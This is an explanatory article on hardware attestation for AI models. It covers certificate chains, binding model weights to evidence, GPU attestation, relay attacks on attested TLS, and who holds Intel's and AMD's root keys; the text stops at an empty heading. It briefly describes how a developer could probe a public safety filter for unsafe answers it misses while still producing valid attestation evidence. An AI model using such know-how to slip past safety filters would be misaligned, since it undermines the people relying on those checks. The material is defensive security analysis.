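# Hardware attestation for AI models: who holds the manufacturer root keys and how they are replaced

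## What does hardware attestation prove, and who takes part in it?

Hardware attestation lets a computer give a remote party signed evidence of the code and configuration loaded on it. The processor, or a security chip beside it, records what the machine loads and signs the record with a key that the machine's operator cannot read. The remote party checks the signature, compares the record with what it expected, and decides whether to interact with the machine. A hospital might refuse to send health records to a server that fails these checks. A company that owns an AI model might store it encrypted on rented computers and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes.

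Ordinary software alone cannot give this assurance, because the operator controls the software. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator that keeps a signed log of everything its AI agent does. The log can be complete and correctly signed even if the operator has secretly swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, because the signature shows only which key signed the log, not which software was using it. Attestation therefore starts from a key in the hardware. The distant party has never seen that hardware and accepts the key only because the chip's manufacturer has certified it.

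### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, changing a single bit produces a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone can therefore check whether two copies of a large program are identical by comparing their hashes.

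A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone alters the data afterwards, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this data, but not who.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder, in this case a particular chip. The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, signed by a higher-level key, and the series is called a certificate chain. AMD's server processors use a three-level chain, in which a root key certifies an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key certifies the chip keys.

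The root key is at the top of the certificate chain. It signs its own certificate, so the certificate proves nothing to anyone who does not already accept the key. A public key that a verifier accepts without further proof is called a trust anchor. In hardware attestation, the trust anchor is usually the manufacturer's root key.

A verifier could store the public key of every chip it wants to check, but *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) explains that verifiers typically store a root certificate instead, because storing individual keys does not scale. Storing a root means trusting every chip that its holder certifies, including chips not yet made, whereas a list of individual keys covers only the listed chips.

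### What the hardware measures

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it loaded. In an ordinary cloud, the operator's hypervisor, the program that lets many customers' virtual machines share one computer, can read and change everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes how AMD's design removes that access. The processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. A small separate processor on the same chip manages the keys, records what each virtual machine loads, and signs reports. Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA differ from AMD's design mostly in naming and firmware details.

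The record consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code, configuration or data. AMD's security processor builds its measurement while it loads the virtual machine, one page of memory at a time:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a hash function with a 384-bit output. Each step takes in the previous digest, so the final value depends on every byte, its location in memory and the loading order. This value typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, the operating system kernel and its start-up files, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state. It does not cover anything the machine reads from disk or downloads after launch, including model weights, unless the software takes further steps.

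An attestation is reliable only if all the hardware and firmware it depends on work correctly. These components form its *trusted computing base (TCB)*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a TCB in general as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. A fault in the security processor's firmware could let an attacker produce a valid-looking report about a machine that is running different software from what the report describes. AMD's reports therefore also list the versions of that firmware and of the processor's microcode.

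### The five roles

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a common vocabulary for attestation in January 2023 as RFC 9334. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, separate the work into roles, five of which matter here:

- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself.
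- The endorser vouches for the attester's abilities, for example by certifying that its signing key exists only inside the hardware.
- The reference value provider supplies reference values, the measurements that approved software or firmware should produce.
- The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party acts on the result, for example by releasing a decryption key.

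One organisation can fill several of these roles. The RFC names a manufacturer as the typical endorser and the typical reference value provider, so the same company usually certifies the chip's key and states which firmware counts as good. It cannot provide reference values for software that a customer writes. With AMD's design, the customer computes the expected measurement of its own virtual machine in advance. This works only if the build is reproducible byte for byte, because even a different timestamp inside a file changes the hash.

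When a computer starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel may measure applications. Each layer provides evidence about the layer above. No layer lies beneath the read-only code to measure it, so an endorser outside the machine has to vouch for it. Thaler and colleagues distinguish evidence, which comes from the attester, from endorsements, which come from someone else and typically concern the bottom layer.

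They also require whoever runs the verifier to decide which endorser may vouch for which component, because the maker of an operating system may be qualified to endorse the operating system but not the processor. If the verifier took the endorser's name from the evidence, the attester could choose its own endorser.

The verifier may be part of the relying party or a separate service. If it is separate, the relying party can forward the evidence to the verifier, or the attester can get a signed result from the verifier and present it as a traveller presents a passport. Either way, the relying party only has to check the verifier's signature and doesn't need to handle the manufacturers' formats, but it must also trust the verifier.

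### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a company has stored an encrypted AI model on a cloud machine with an AMD processor. The company is the relying party and runs its own verifier. After the machine starts, software inside the TEE requests the decryption key.

1. Challenge. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody can feasibly guess. Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, describe its purpose as freshness: evidence that contains the nonce cannot be older than the nonce.
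2. Measurement. The security processor retrieves the digest that it recorded when the virtual machine launched. The nonce dates the signature and leaves the age of the measurement open, so a fresh report can describe a launch that happened weeks ago.
3. Signing. The software in the TEE hands the security processor up to 64 bytes of its own choice, here a hash of the nonce together with the public key of its encrypted network connection. The security processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and a chip identifier, and signs everything with the chip key. The inclusion of the connection's key shows the company that the connection ends inside the TEE and not at some program of the operator's.
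4. Chain check. The verifier obtains the certificates for the chip key and the intermediate key and follows the signatures up to AMD's root. It compares that root with a copy stored in its own software, a practice known as pinning. If it simply downloaded the root each time, an attacker on the network could substitute another. It also checks that the chip identifier and firmware versions in the certificate agree with the report, and that the chip key's signature on the report is valid.
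5. Revocation check. The verifier consults the manufacturer's list of certificates that nobody should accept any longer.
6. Comparison. The verifier compares the measurement with the reference value, the firmware versions with the minimum it has set, and the 64 bytes with the hash it expects. It also checks settings such as debug mode, which must be off.
7. Decision. The verifier issues its result, which may be a plain yes or no or a longer list of findings. The company applies its own policy to the result and releases the key or withholds it.

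### Which check catches which lie

An invented attestation report shows how the work is divided. It is much shorter than a real one, which is about a kilobyte. SVN stands for security version number, a counter the manufacturer raises when a firmware component gets a security fix.

| Entry | Value in the report | What the verifier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data chosen by the software | 7c1e… | 7c1e…, computed from its own nonce |
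| Software measurement | a4f0… | a4f0…, the reference value |
| Firmware SVN | 12 | 11 or higher |
| Chip identifier | 51d2… | the identifier in the chip key's certificate |
| Signature | made with the chip key | valid, with a chain to the pinned root |

A dishonest operator might save this report, restart the machine with altered software, and send the old report in response to the next challenge. The signature is still valid and the measurement is still the approved one, but the new challenge contains a different nonce, so the first entry no longer matches and the verifier rejects the report.

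The operator might instead request a fresh report from the altered machine, which runs an extra program that copies every prompt. This report contains the correct nonce, but the hardware has recorded the measurement b93c… instead of the a4f0… that the verifier expects. The operator cannot change the recorded measurement because any edit to the report invalidates its signature.

Sokolov tried both lies on an emulated Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a type of security chip that accumulates measurements in registers. A good report with a fresh nonce passed. When he changed the register that stood for the AI model, the signature remained valid but the comparison with the reference value failed. The old report failed under a new nonce, and an attempt to attach a forged record of the agent's output to a valid report also failed. The experiment shows that the logic works on a small scale. The module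 was software, a hash stood in for the model, and the simplified verifier did not check any chain to a manufacturer.

That chain lets a verifier detect a fake chip. An operator can write a program that imitates the security processor, generates its own key pair and signs the measurements the verifier expects. The signature is valid for the operator's key, but the chain check fails because no manufacturer has certified that key. If the operator also invents an intermediate key and a root, the chain is complete but leads to the wrong root. A verifier with a pinned copy of the manufacturer's root will detect the mismatch.

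An attestation report can be accurate even when the firmware is outdated. For example, the chip may be real and the software approved, but the report lists a security version number (SVN) of 9, which marks firmware with a known vulnerability. The verifier catches this only if its owner has set a minimum SVN. AMD's design makes it difficult to overstate the version. The chip derives its signing key from a secret in the silicon and the firmware versions, and the key for one version does not reveal the key for another.

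The minimum also must be updated as people learn more about old firmware. Thaler and colleagues give the case of an endorser that declares firmware with a certain hash trustworthy, then declares it untrustworthy after someone finds a vulnerability. Both statements carry genuine signatures. A party that relays them could pass on only the older one, and an expiry date does not prevent this until the older statement expires. The verifier therefore needs a source it trusts to supply the current statements.

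### What a passing result means

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that these measurements were signed after the challenge went out, with a key that the manufacturer had certified and, as far as the verifier could tell, had not revoked. People usually draw the stronger conclusion that a genuine chip loaded this software. That is reasonable as long as the key has never left the chip, the TCB works correctly and the manufacturer certifies only keys in real chips.

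An attestation result does not show that the code is free of faults. A measurement identifies software without assessing its quality, so a program with a back door still produces a stable, valid measurement. The launch measurement also stays the same if an attacker breaks into the virtual machine after launch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the point to a public agency that scores grant proposals with a language model. Attestation can help an applicant establish that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the unaltered proposal. Model audits, bias analyses and human reviewers are needed to assess whether the score was fair.

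Attestation also doesn't prove that the operator is honest. An operator can switch the machine off, refuse to deliver a report, or watch the timing of the virtual machine's activity for hints about its contents. It also has physical access to the hardware. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's design assumes that the host will not physically attack the chip or the memory connections, even though the host in current clouds is usually the company that runs the hypervisor, which the design treats as hostile.

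The procedure cannot test whether the manufacturer's certificate is true, because every check relies on it. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the installation of keys at the factory can forge evidence. If the manufacturer generates a chip's key outside the chip and copies it in, the key is unencrypted at some point, and its secrecy depends on physical protection that can be as simple as locked doors. If the chip generates its own key, the private half never has to leave the chip, but the manufacturer must still make sure that the public half it certifies came from the chip. Otherwise, an attacker could get a certificate for their own key and use that key to sign any measurement, and the report would pass all the checks above. Someone could also forge reports this way if the manufacturer knowingly certified a key that isn't in any chip.

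## How can attestation show which AI model is running?

Even a genuine report from an uncompromised chip does not identify the AI model. The launch measurement excludes files that the virtual machine reads after it starts, which usually include the model. The measurement is therefore the same whether the machine loads the approved model, an outdated version or a cheaper substitute.

One reason to load a model's weights after launch is their size. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, take up about 15 gigabytes. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version in Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud (AWS). An enclave can need several times as much memory as the size of its start-up image, so they sent the weights in after launch. Attestation can leave a similar gap for ordinary cloud applications.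 The open-source system Confidential Containers attests the operating system but not the application's own image, because measuring large images would take too long, according to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A verifier therefore learns that a trusted Linux kernel is running, but not which application runs on it.

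Besides the weights, the *model artifact* includes the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), and any adapters (small files of extra weights that specialise the model for a task). Changing any of these can change the model's answers. The usual solution is for the hardware to measure a program, which then identifies the model artifact.

### Four ways to tie a model to the evidence

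A program can hash the model artifact into a measurement register. Intel's TDX gives each protected virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain, one measurement that the hardware fixes at launch and four registers that software can extend. Software can add entries to these four registers while the machine runs, but it cannot erase or overwrite existing ones. The registers suit a model that loads once and stays loaded.

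A loader in the start-up image can check the model's files before accepting them. The developer puts the loader in the image along with a manifest, which lists the files and their hashes, and the loader refuses any file whose hash differs. The launch measurement covers both the loader and the manifest. The verifier infers which model is running from the image, because the evidence contains no separate hash of the model. A new model therefore requires a new image and a new reference value.

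The program can also put a hash of the model in the 64 bytes that software may add to each report. The processor signs these bytes without interpreting them. Since every request produces a new report, this field suits information that changes often. Yang and colleagues use it to identify pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops as demand changes. They decided against recording pods in a register because its value would change constantly, its log would grow without limit, and a verifier would need the machine's full history to interpret the value. A server that switches adapters between customers would have the same problem if it recorded them in a register.

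Finally, the owner of the model can withhold the decryption key for the weights until a machine passes attestation, as in the previous section's example. This protects the weights from theft and lets the owner know where they can run. A user of the service learns nothing from this unless they check the evidence too.

With all four methods, the hardware attests only to the software that hashed the model or requested the key. A malicious program could hash the approved model, load another and send a report with the approved hash. The verifier detects this only because the program's own measurement doesn't match the expected value.

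### A worked example with Intel TDX

Yang and colleagues give the rule by which TDX updates a register, where || means that one string follows the other:

new register = SHA-384(old register || data)

Suppose a loader has already recorded its own settings in the register, which now contains 8d27…. It reads four files (weights, tokenizer, configuration and adapter), hashes each one and writes the hashes into a manifest. It then hashes the manifest and extends the register with the result. The values below are invented and shortened. The right-hand column shows what happens if the operator replaces only the adapter.

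| Value | Approved adapter | Swapped adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the adapter file | 5b08… | f7a3… |
| Hash of the manifest | c41e… | 2b99… |
| Register before the manifest | 8d27… | 8d27… |
| Register after the manifest | e650… | 71cd… |

The adapter may be less than one percent of the model's size, but the final value is completely different. The operator cannot correct this value afterwards, because extending the register again with the approved manifest hash produces a third value, SHA-384(71cd… || c41e…), and nobody has a practical way to find data that would change 71cd… to e650….

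Before it can use the result, the verifier needs the hash of the approved manifest from someone it trusts to say which model that is. It also needs to know what else was added to the register and in what order, because changing the order changes the value. The machine usually sends this information as an event log. The log is unsigned, but the verifier can detect a false one by recomputing the register from it and comparing the result with the signed value. With the log, the verifier can see that the manifest entry is wrong, and with the manifest it can see that only the adapter changed. It also needs reference values for the firmware, kernel and loader, because a malicious loader could record c41e… and still use the swapped adapter.

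A company can publish the hash of a secret model. Users can then check that they are getting the same model as last week, or the one an auditor examined, without seeing the weights or learning anything else about it.

The configuration belongs in the manifest for a reason that the arithmetic of adapters makes clear. The most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices A and B. For an input h, an adapted layer computes

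f(h) = Wh + λB(Ah)

where λ is a scaling factor. If λ is zero, the correct adapter is loaded and its hash matches, but it has no effect. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested this on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In all 144 comparisons, the output with λ at zero was identical to the output without an adapter, and the output with the adapter switched on was different. Their service therefore fixes the scaling factor as part of the approved software.

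### Releasing the key, and what happens after the check

Li and colleagues built a service for three parties who do not fully trust one another: a cloud operator that supplies the machine, a company that owns a private adapter, and a client that sends confidential text. The company and the client each connect to the trust domain and verify it separately. Each sends a random challenge, and the service's report includes a 64-byte hash that covers the challenge, the connection's public key, a session identifier, the party's role, the application's name and the event log's hash.

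If the usual checks pass, the owner sends the decryption key and the client sends its text. The service decrypts the adapter inside the trust domain, using an encryption method that detects any change to the encrypted file.

On real TDX hardware, three normal starts passed. The researchers then altered the program while leaving its self-reported name unchanged, and in another test they altered the start-up parameters. Both times the measurements failed to match and neither party sent its secret. However, Intel's status information listed the rented cloud machine's firmware as out of date, so the researchers' planned strict policy rejected every report. They accepted the outdated status to continue, which weakens the result.

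Many programs verify a file's hash and then pass the file's location to other software, which opens the file again. Li and colleagues replaced the weights between these two steps, and all 180 outputs changed even though the hash check had passed. When the loader instead passed on the exact bytes it had checked, all 180 outputs stayed correct. A read-only file system also solved the problem, because nobody could replace the file. A manifest check therefore proves little unless the verifier also knows how the loader gets from the checked file to the model in memory. Someone has to inspect the loader's code to determine this before approving its measurement.

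### When the model runs on a GPU

Li and colleagues ran their model on a CPU. Larger models need GPUs, which the CPU's protection does not automatically cover, so a report from the CPU alone does not show where the weights and prompts go next. Some recent NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100, have their own protected mode and sign evidence about their firmware and settings with a key that NVIDIA has certified. *Composite attestation* binds the evidence from the CPU and the GPU together so that a verifier can check it as a whole.

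Separate CPU and GPU reports would show that a good CPU and a good GPU exist, but the GPU might be in another building. An operator could pass on a valid report from a protected GPU while the virtual machine sends its data to an ordinary one. The remote verifier cannot observe the connection inside the computer, so it has to rely on something at one end of that connection.

The software in the CPU's TEE requests evidence from the GPU and sets up an encrypted session with it under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices inside a computer. Only the software and the GPU hold the session keys, so the device receiving the data must be the one that supplied the evidence. The software then includes the GPU's evidence in what the CPU signs. The verifier can rely on the software's report because the CPU has measured that software. The GPU's evidence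 covers its driver, firmware and configuration but not the weights, so the verifier still depends on the CPU side to identify the model.

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. They used a formal verification tool to check that an attacker who controls the host cannot forge or replay the system's evidence. The proof treats the CPU environment and the GPU as a single unit and assumes that the session between them already exists, so it does not cover an operator who reassigns the GPU. They also excluded physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. The prototype sent the GPU's evidence to a checking service run by NVIDIA, so NVIDIA was both the endorser and the verifier of that evidence.

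### Attesting training, tests and safety filters

PAL\*M attests to operations on a model as well as the model's identity. For each operation, such as fine-tuning, testing or answering a prompt, the software hashes the inputs and outputs and adds these hashes, the operation's name and a challenge to the CPU's report. A report on fine-tuning can show that a model came from a certain base model and dataset. A verifier can then use the model's hash to link that report to a later one showing that the same model produced a given answer.

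Training data created a difficulty, because large datasets stay on a disk that the operator controls and the training program reads them in random order. An ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the individual records d₁ to dₙ:

H = h(d₁ || 1) × h(d₂ || 2) × … × h(dₙ || n)

The multiplication takes place in a finite field defined by a 2,048-bit prime number, and the product is the same in any order. Each record's hash includes its position in the dataset, so the operator cannot return record 5 undetected when the program requests record 2. The method adds about 2.5 milliseconds per record. This made little difference to fine-tuning, but it increased the time for a simple statistical count over a large collection of books from 332 minutes to 577.

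Schnabl and colleagues used attestation to connect a model to its safety tests. An auditor may want to keep its test questions secret so that the developer cannot train on them, and the developer wants to keep its weights secret. Both encrypt their material and send it to a TEE, which runs the tests and signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the score. The statement is added to a transparency log, a public append-only record in which others can detect secret or altered entries. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE loads the model, checks its hash against the log and returns the answer with a report that links it to the model, prompt and score.

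The prototype could hold only a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to four bits. In the protocol, a TEE does the rounding and attests that the rounded model came from the full one, but it cannot attest that the two behave alike. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rounded model in the enclave answered 51.4 percent of the questions correctly and the full model on a GPU answered 58.9 percent, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A user of the full model would be relying on a score measured on a somewhat different model.

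Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attested a safety filter rather than a model. Their enclave starts with a public program that contains the filter, then loads a developer's private agent, which the hardware does not measure. Every prompt and answer passes through the public program, which includes a hash of both in the attestation report. The researchers altered the filter's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification failed every time. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave at its provider. The evidence therefore shows which outside service the program called, but the user has to trust that service about which model ran.

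### What the studies measured as overhead

The four studies report very different costs, mostly because they compared their systems with different things.

| Study | Hardware | Compared with | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | AWS Nitro, CPU only | the same number of CPU cores without an enclave | 2.2 times the price per token |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | the same work on TDX without PAL\*M's measurements | 4 to 13% more time for a 50-prompt chat |
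| Jin and colleagues | AWS Nitro, model outside | an ordinary cloud machine | 34% more delay on average, 18.5 times the hourly price |
| Li and colleagues | Intel TDX, CPU only | the same model in the same trust domain | 0.94% more time |

Li and colleagues' figure is so low because both sides of the comparison ran inside TDX. It therefore measures the overhead of their service's communication and scheduling, but not that of TDX itself. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a factor of about 48. They state the factor as 21.7, but in their table that is the ratio between an ordinary CPU and a GPU. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU, and they expect a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about a factor of five.

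The abstract of *PAL\*M* gives an overhead below 11 percent for common operations. The paper's tables go slightly above that, and they calculate overhead as a share of the total time instead of the original time, which makes it look smaller. The table above uses the original time. Producing evidence for a single prompt added much more overhead. With Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, and hashing the model accounted for nearly all of the increase. A provider could spread this extra time over a long conversation, as the 50-prompt test did.

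These results suggest that attestation is practical for small models, but they give little information about the largest ones. PAL\*M is the only one of the four systems that ran a model on a GPU inside the attested environment. Its largest model had eight billion parameters, and its design assumes that the weights fit in one GPU's memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

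### Model signing

Model publishers can now sign their models so that users can detect altered copies, as software developers have long done with their programs. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a specification for this called Model Signing. The model's publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with its own long-term key or through Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore checks the publisher's identity through an existing login, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and records the signature in a public log.

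A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. The signature is the same on every computer that has a copy, even one that verifies it and then runs a different model. Attestation describes a particular machine, but a hash alone in a report does not show where the model came from. A verifier can combine the two by using the signed manifest as its reference value. In the example above, the publisher's signature would confirm that the manifest with the hash c41e… belongs to the approved model, and the TDX register would show that the loader had read those files. The verifier then depends on two trust anchors, one for the publisher's identity and one for the chip.

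### Later changes and actual behaviour

A hash in a register identifies the model as it was when loaded. Like the launch measurement, it stays the same if an attacker later changes the weights in memory. Developers can make such changes harder. The service by Li and colleagues runs without administrator rights, prevents other programs from inspecting its memory and blocks loading a second adapter over the first. After setup, Yang and colleagues' system switches irreversibly to a mode that rejects any new container requesting special privileges. Both methods depend on the measured software having no exploitable faults.

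Knowing which model is running is also a poor way to predict its behaviour. A harmless conversion to another file format changes the hash completely, while a model with an approved hash can still give dangerous answers to prompts that nobody tested. Jin and colleagues say that their evidence does not prove safety. The filter in their experiment, Llama Guard 3, found only 54 percent of the unsafe content in a standard set of chats. Users must be able to inspect the filter, so a dishonest developer can inspect it too and search for harmful answers that it lets through. The developer's evidence would still be valid, and it might make users trust the agent more than they should. Jin and colleagues suggest that users insist on filters that the research community has tested and recommends, which means relying on people rather than hardware to judge safety.

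### Does the evidence come from the machine that gets the prompt?

A user might receive valid evidence about the right model and still send the prompt to the wrong computer. *Attested TLS* is meant to prevent this by tying the evidence to a connection made with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. In 2026, researchers published two separate findings about weaknesses in attested TLS.

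*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a diversion attack on Intel's attested TLS protocol and a draft protocol from the IETF. In ordinary TLS, a certificate confirms the server's name. Both protocols replaced that certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learned which software it had reached but not whose machine it was running on. An attacker could redirect the connection to any machine that ran the same software in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A single compromised TEE would therefore endanger every client that used the protocol, which makes a leaked chip key more dangerous.

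The other finding, which led to the public vulnerability record CVE-2026-33697, concerns relay attacks, in which a client accepts evidence from a different machine from the one it is connected to. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), names one product, the confidential AI system Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. The finders consider the problem much wider. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report that they analysed seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens it, and found all seven insecure. The underlying research paper has passed peer review for the ESORICS 2026 security conference.

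The attack requires the short-lived private key that the TEE uses for its connections, which explains why sources seem to disagree about whether attested TLS resists relays. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes it as robust against them if the report includes data such as the server's certificate, while the researchers who found the attack consider a report with the server's public key insecure. Including the public key is enough as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, which Li and colleagues also assume. If the private key leaks through a software fault or poor random numbers, the evidence no longer shows where the connection ends. The same condition applies to the nonce and public key in the AMD example in the previous section.

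In a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar reports that the IETF and the attestation group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry association, acknowledged both findings. The consortium's group archived its implementation on 22 July 2026, and the IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. The IETF has also set up a working group for attested TLS, called SEAT. According to Sardar (2026), who argued for its creation, it is the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis, the mathematical checking of a protocol's design.

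The group has not settled on a replacement. The finders want attestation to take place after the handshake, when both sides share a secret that the report can include, and the company Privasys moved two of its implementations to that approach in September 2026. Other participants have proposed a revised version of attestation during the handshake, which the finders consider still vulnerable. In September, the finders also assessed Meta's AI system and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast as still vulnerable. The finders have an interest in the outcome because they are promoting their own design, and their document is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed. But the withdrawn draft and security advisories from three affected vendors support the central finding.

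Until a new standard exists, a client that wants to know which model receives its prompt has to check the server's identity and the server's software separately. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats the service's identity, the protected environment and the keys that can decrypt the client's message as separate things that an attacker might obtain. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a machine should vouch for it, so that a client can reject a genuine chip in an unknown location. The client would then trust that organisation to prevent physical attacks, as well as trusting the chip's manufacturer.

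## Who holds the manufacturer roots for AI hardware today?

An AI server usually contains chips from more than one manufacturer, and a verifier has to trust each of them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied NVIDIA's protected mode on a server with two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. To check evidence from such a server, a verifier needs AMD's root key for the processors and NVIDIA's for the GPUs. With Intel processors, it would need Intel's root key instead of AMD's.

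Each company vouches only for its own chips, so having two roots does not mean that either chip is checked twice. The processor's chain also matters more, because NVIDIA's protected mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and that virtual machine has full control over the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

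The manufacturers call their root and intermediate keys *certificate authorities (CAs)*, the general term for anyone who issues certificates.

### Intel

Intel has two kinds of TEE. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the older one, isolates part of a program in an *enclave*, while TDX isolates a whole virtual machine. Both depend on one root, the Intel SGX Root CA. Intel (2020) sets out the certificates below it in its *SGX PCK Certificate and Certificate Revocation List Profile Specification*, and Intel's certification service uses the same certificates for TDX. The chain from root to evidence has five steps:

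1. Root. Intel's root key signs its own certificate and those of two intermediate keys.
2. Intermediate key. The Processor CA covers machines with a single processor package, and the Platform CA covers machines with several.
3. Chip key. The intermediate key certifies a provisioning certification key (PCK), which belongs to one processor package or one multi-package machine.
4. Attestation key. An Intel enclave uses the PCK to sign a statement that genuine hardware created a further key, the attestation key.
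5. Quote. Another enclave, the quoting enclave, signs the machine's evidence with the attestation key. Intel calls the result a quote.

Intel's root allows only one level of intermediate keys below it, and those keys cannot create further authorities. A PCK cannot issue certificates at all, so the statement in step 4 is a signature inside the quote, and the verifier has to check that signature separately from the certificates.

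According to Intel's specification, TDX machines share Intel's root and intermediate keys, but those keys sign certificates and revocation lists, never quotes. The PCK is unique to one package or machine and to its TCB version, so two identical servers have different PCKs. Some accounts of TDX wrongly describe a single global Intel key that signs all its evidence. They are partly right, because anyone who controlled the shared root key could forge evidence for a TDX machine that does not exist.

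Besides a public key, the PCK certificate gives a verifier the machine's identity and the security version numbers of 16 TCB components. For machines with several processor packages, it can also include a flag that shows whether Intel's registration service keeps a copy of the "platform root keys". These are the machine's own top-level secrets and are separate from the manufacturer root. If the flag is set, the secrecy of that machine's keys depends on Intel's servers as well as on the chips.

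The same Intel root also certifies a key that signs TCB data, Intel's statements about the firmware versions of its platforms. Verifiers therefore rely on this root to check both that a chip is genuine and that its firmware is current.

Third parties can control only the last part of the chain. Intel lets them write and sign their own quoting enclave, according to *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, its guide to SGX attestation. A cloud company could use one to control how its machines produce quotes, but it would still need Intel's certificate for the underlying PCK.

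### AMD

AMD has a separate root for each product line. The *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) covers the server processors code-named Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin. Siena shares Genoa's root, so a verifier that accepts all four has to pin three roots, and a new generation can add another. Separate roots limit the damage from a theft, since someone who stole the Milan root key could not certify a fake Turin chip.

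AMD's certificate chain is shorter than Intel's. The AMD Root Key (ARK) certifies an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key (ASK). The ASK certifies the chip key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The chip's security processor signs the attestation report with the VCEK, without a quoting enclave. The VCEK is unique to a chip and its firmware versions, so it changes when the firmware does.

AMD's Key Distribution System (KDS) creates each chip certificate when someone requests it over the internet. The request contains the product name, the chip's identifier and the firmware versions, but no public key, so AMD must be able to work out the chip's public key from data it has kept. It cannot have stored a key for every possible request, because the version fields for a Milan chip allow more than 500 million combinations. AMD's specification leaves open what this data is and whether AMD could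 also compute the private keys from it. If it could, AMD would be able to sign reports as any of its chips without physical access to them.

AMD describes the KDS as a system of hardware security modules (HSMs) with supporting hardware and software. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them without revealing them. AMD uses the ASK to sign a new certificate for every request, so it has to keep that key available to an online service. It uses the ARK far less often and could keep it offline, but does not state whether it does. The root certificate lists "Off-line CRL Signing" among the ARK's permitted uses, but this is a standard label for permission to sign revocation lists and does not indicate where the key is kept.

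#### The key for cloud providers

Cloud providers can use a key that belongs to one provider and one set of firmware versions instead of one chip, as AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes. AMD derives the key from a 256-bit seed that differs for each combination of provider and product. The provider obtains the certificate and key material from the KDS and loads the key into its machines. A separate intermediate key, the ASVK, certifies the VLEK under the same product root.

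The VLEK certificate contains the provider's identifier in place of the chip's. This helps a client that wants to know whose machine it has reached, which the attested TLS protocols in the previous section did not settle. But the client can no longer check that the chip identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report, as described in the first section. The provider's machines with the same product and firmware also share the key, so a leak would affect all of them. Because the key originates at AMD and not in the chip, its secrecy depends on every system that handles it on the way.

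#### What users have to trust AMD for

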